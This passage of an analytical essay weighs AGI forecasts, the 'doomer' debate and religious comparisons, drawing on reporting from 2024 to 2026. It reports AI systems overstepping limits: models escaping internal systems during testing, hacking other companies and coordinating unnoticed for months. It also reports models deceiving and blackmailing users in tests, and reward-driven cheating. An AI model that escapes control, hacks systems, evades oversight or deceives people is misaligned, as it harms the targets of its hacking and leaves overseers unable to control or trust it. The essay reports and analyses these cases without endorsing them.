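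Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on November 27, expects a much longer wait. He gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040, more than 5,500 days after Altman's post. Altman's estimate of a few thousand days will look accurate or even cautious if Patel is right, but he will have to rely on his caveat that "it may take longer" if Erdil is.

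These forecasters have seen the same proofs, and much of their disagreement is about how well success in mathematics predicts success in other work. Mathematical problems are clearly stated and a computer can often check the answers, but most jobs are messier. In a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He described experiments that try to measure it, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The models still struggled with such complex work. They have improved since July, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how well a model would run a café.

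LeCun said in early 2025 that merely making language models bigger would not produce human-level AI, and Fortune reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree. This claim hasn't really been tested, because companies also trained models to reason and to carry out long tasks as agents. LeCun may have been right about scaling alone, but anyone who took his remark as a reason to expect slow progress was misled.

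### Cures and the end of poverty

The 2024 forecasts also described what advanced AI would accomplish. Amodei's list, which the National Catholic Reporter quoted, includes "the defeat of most diseases" and "the lifting of billions of people out of poverty." Hassabis spoke of curing most diseases within a decade or two. Altman looked forward to fixing the climate and founding a space colony, but he gave no date, saying only that such triumphs would "eventually" become commonplace.

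AI has not cured cancer or made the world's poor noticeably richer. The most advanced effort that Hassabis leads is Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff that designs drugs with the help of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He believes that moving drug discovery from the lab to computer simulation can make it "1,000 times more efficient." In February 2026 the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical trials, the stage before a drug is tested on people, and the company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026). Even a drug that does well usually needs several more years of testing after entering clinical trials.

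Amodei can fairly say that the benefits he predicted are not yet due. He predicted that powerful AI, once it exists, could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If such AI arrived at the end of 2026, the cures would be due between 2031 and 2036. He expected this delay because experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is, and intelligence, he wrote, "isn't magic fairy dust." He was even less confident about poverty, because economic growth depends on institutions and human choices that can't simply be calculated with a better model.

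Wong's 2024 essay treated promises about AI capability and promises about medicine as one, and the executives had encouraged this by announcing them together, but they should be judged separately. Capability has progressed faster than most skeptics thought possible. That makes the medical promises more believable, because research is one of the things holding medicine back. But a system that can prove theorems does little to remove the other obstacles, which Amodei named. At Davos in January 2026, he still spoke of cures as something to come, saying that AI "will help us cure cancer" in a conversation the World Economic Forum released as a podcast.

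The loose terms cause the most trouble here, because Amodei counts his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and nobody has agreed on what would mark that arrival. If Altman's remark about AGI whooshing by settled the matter, the count would have begun by January 2026 at the latest, and most diseases should be beaten by 2036. By Hassabis's estimate, there is an even chance that the count won't begin this decade, and the deadline could then fall in the 2040s.

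## Believers in Silicon Valley and the comparison with religion

Some people in the industry already act on their forecasts, although AGI has no agreed definition. Wong spent time among them in San Francisco in the spring of 2025, while President Trump's changing tariffs were unsettling the economy. In *Silicon Valley Braces for Chaos*, Wong (2025) reported that people there seemed to think the tariff turmoil was nothing compared with what they expected from AI.

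In *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, Warzel summarized Wong's findings, writing that politics and the economy are "essentially irrelevant" to the true believers. He called such people "AGI-pilled," slang for someone convinced that superintelligence is coming soon. Warzel wrote that the rational response to that conviction probably involves some mix of building a bunker, quitting your job and joining the cause.

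"Rational" is a fair word for all this, though Warzel found it a little mad. Someone who expects AI to remake the economy within a few years has less reason to worry about a tariff, so indifference to the news doesn't show that they are ignoring evidence. Indifference to politics is harder to defend, even if they are right about AI. Governments decide who may buy advanced chips and what safety rules developers must follow, so anyone who expects superintelligence soon should care a great deal about who governs.

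### The doomers of 2025

That August, Wong turned to people who also expect AI to become enormously powerful but fear the result. According to the subtitle of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming more panicked and "harder to dismiss." The essay follows Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who both lead organizations that try to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards. He was spending more effort raising public awareness than on research, and was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, said AI companies "still have no plan" to keep control of what they might build within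 two years.

Wong did not adopt their forecasts. The *AI 2027* scenario, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, struck Wong as "at once fastidious and fan-fictional." Wong wrote that executives' warnings of doom were "perversely excellent marketing" because they made the product sound powerful. Wong also tried GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month, and found that it could not reliably count the B's in "blueberry." Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, told Wong that an AI model in a hospital or school is more dangerous because of its shortcomings.

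But *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* also describes evidence that supports the doomers. In simulated tests, leading models had deceived and blackmailed users. Researchers had designed those tests to bring out bad behavior, so the results show what the models could do but are weak evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. Outside the tests, chatbots seemed to be driving some people into psychotic episodes. Wong thought such failures were narrowing the gap between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction. A chatbot that convinces a lonely person it is human is a faulty product today, and it also gives some idea of what a more capable system could do. Raji, who is not a doomer, agreed that today's shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow."

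Wong took the doomers seriously mainly because a tiny number of people were shaping a very consequential technology with little public input. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that hairdressers face more regulation than AI companies. This is a good argument for regulating the companies, but an odd reason to listen to doomers in particular, since it would be just as strong if all their forecasts were wrong.

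### Wong's change of view in 2026

A year later, Wong was worried about the models themselves. That August, Wong (2026) wrote in *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* that "it is past time to start worrying." During routine testing, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had broken out of internal systems and reached the open internet. The three American companies reported that their models had then hacked into other companies. OpenAI's models had coordinated with one another for months before anyone at the company noticed.

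Wong traced the trouble to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The model learns to get the result by whatever means work, including cheating. In Wong's account, the crisis began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, five weeks before the essay in which Wong treated those models as unproven. By 2026, Wong considered them almost solely responsible for sustaining the AI boom.

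Wong remained suspicious of the companies' motives. OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public soon, and a story about models too clever to contain might appeal to investors. Wong wrote that the industry's doomsday prophecies had been "both sincere and cynical." This time, though, Wong also relied on experts outside the companies. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, expected criminals and intelligence agencies to be hacking with swarms of AI agents within months. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety and has worked with several of the developers, said that nobody had checked whether the models were plotting anything during training. These experts could judge how serious the incidents were, but much of the available information came from the developers.

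The worst possibility Wong raised was that groups of agents could effectively undermine human instructions. Wong called this speculation, though far better grounded than it had been a year earlier. So Wong had come to share some of the doomers' alarm about human control of AI without endorsing their forecast of extinction.

### What the religious comparison can establish

In 2024, Wong compared belief in superintelligence to religion, calling the executives "modern messiahs." Critics who make this comparison may mean that the language resembles prophecy, that the believers ignore evidence, or that the belief is false. Each claim needs its own support, and critics often support only the first.

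AI forecasts resemble older stories of transformation and redemption, a comparison made in an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization. Their turning point is the "Singularity," when machines surpass human intelligence and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Optimists expect this to lead to a utopia of abundance, while doomers expect disaster. The essay concludes that because the prophesied apocalypse is like earlier ones, the warnings are less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties."

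A warning's resemblance to religious prophecy is not a reason to dismiss it. The Book of Revelation describes plagues, but nobody should ignore an epidemiologist because of that. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, which is a better reason to start out doubtful, though a limited one. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to look back on it, so every generation that checks the record will find only false alarms. Many of the older predictions also rested on scripture or revelation, while much of the case about AI rests on abilities that outsiders can measure.

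The comparison is more useful for judging how much weight to give the believers' conviction. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, observes that standard beliefs in AI circles, including the fear of a malign AGI, help intensify a romantic feeling of being at the center of something big, whether or not they are true. If he is right, the conviction of so many clever people in San Francisco is poor evidence for these beliefs, because the beliefs would attract them even if they were false. This does not weaken the evidence from a mathematical proof, which outsiders can check without sharing the excitement.

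Some of the religious vocabulary comes from the critics. Wong's 2025 essay uses "Digital God" to parody the executives' sales pitch. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present a God-like superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This is mainly an accusation about power, and it could be fair even if superintelligence does arrive. Politicians use the same vocabulary more loosely. Wong reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had dismissed people who wanted regulation and feared job losses as a "doomer cult," although a person can hold both views without expecting an apocalypse.

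### Whether the believers respond to evidence

*AI 2027* is a test case for the charge that believers ignore evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told Wong in August 2025 that they had already moved their forecast for superintelligence to a later date. In November 2026 their group made its forecasts sharply earlier in response to new evidence.

A critic could answer that failed prophets also move their dates. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return by March 1844, settled on a day that October after the first deadline passed. But Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their date long before it arrived, and their group has since moved its forecasts in the other direction, which looks like ordinary forecasting. Still, these revisions show only that they will change the date, not what would persuade them that superintelligence isn't coming.

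Soares's position is less open to evidence. He told Wong that AI's present faults can look small and correctable because the technology is still "young and dumb," but that a mistake with a far more powerful model could mean extinction. He compared the companies' safety measures to seat belts in a car heading for a cliff. On this view, success in controlling today's models is little evidence against the danger. Soares's reasoning has the same form as the promoters' excuse for current faults, which Warzel had criticized. Soares may still be right, because a danger that appears only in very capable systems would show few signs beforehand, but that also makes his claim hard to disprove.

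Critics also suspect that the belief is insincere. This became harder to maintain, at least about the staff, in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left with no vested equity, because he had worked there for four months and employees must stay for six before any shares vest. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

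Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Tegmark had told Wong something similar a year earlier. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

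Hubinger gave a probability and admitted a serious gap in his own company's work, which people reciting a creed do not usually do. This also fits poorly with O'Sullivan's picture of leaders who claim that only they can keep humanity safe. None of this shows that the danger is real, since sincere people can be mistaken, and it does not show what the chief executives privately think.

### Newport's technical objection

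Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was appalled by these statements. He responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, then set out his main points more briefly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he wrote, it is "many, many key technical innovations away," and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will find the missing ideas by programming better versions of themselves. Newport called this a story that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s to avoid engaging with the technical details.

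Newport uses religious language freely, including "digital God" and "AI messiah," but his technical objection doesn't depend on it. The objection is about engineering and would apply equally to a company whose staff had no grand feelings about AI. It also gives believers a definite claim to answer. The weakest part is his reply on self-improvement, where he relies on the idea's resemblance to older claims. An idea from the 1960s can become practical once the machines are good enough, and people can measure whether AI now speeds up AI research.

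One reader objected in a comment on the post that the best models scored at most 2 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 but had solved it by September. Another replied that benchmarks are self-contained knowledge checks and don't measure raw intelligence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Newport did not name the innovations he thought were missing, and each such result makes it harder to accept that there are many.

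His other main argument is that belief in superintelligence does harm even if it is false. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. Newport blamed this attitude for OpenAI's hacking incident, saying the company had removed restrictions from its agents because it badly wanted to do well on a test it regarded as a milestone. He acknowledged that the planned share sale may have added pressure. He expects more such incidents, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk," and thinks the companies could avoid them by focusing on useful products.

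In explaining the same events, Newport emphasizes what the developers believe, while Wong emphasizes how they train their models. Both may be partly right, since the training can teach a model to cheat and an ambitious company can give it the opportunity. Wong's explanation fits the wider pattern better, because models from Meta and Moonshot also broke out, and Newport's complaint is about OpenAI and Anthropic. If the training method is the main cause, Newport's remedy would not remove the problem, because a company that cared only about useful products would still face it whenever it used reinforcement learning to make its agents more capable.
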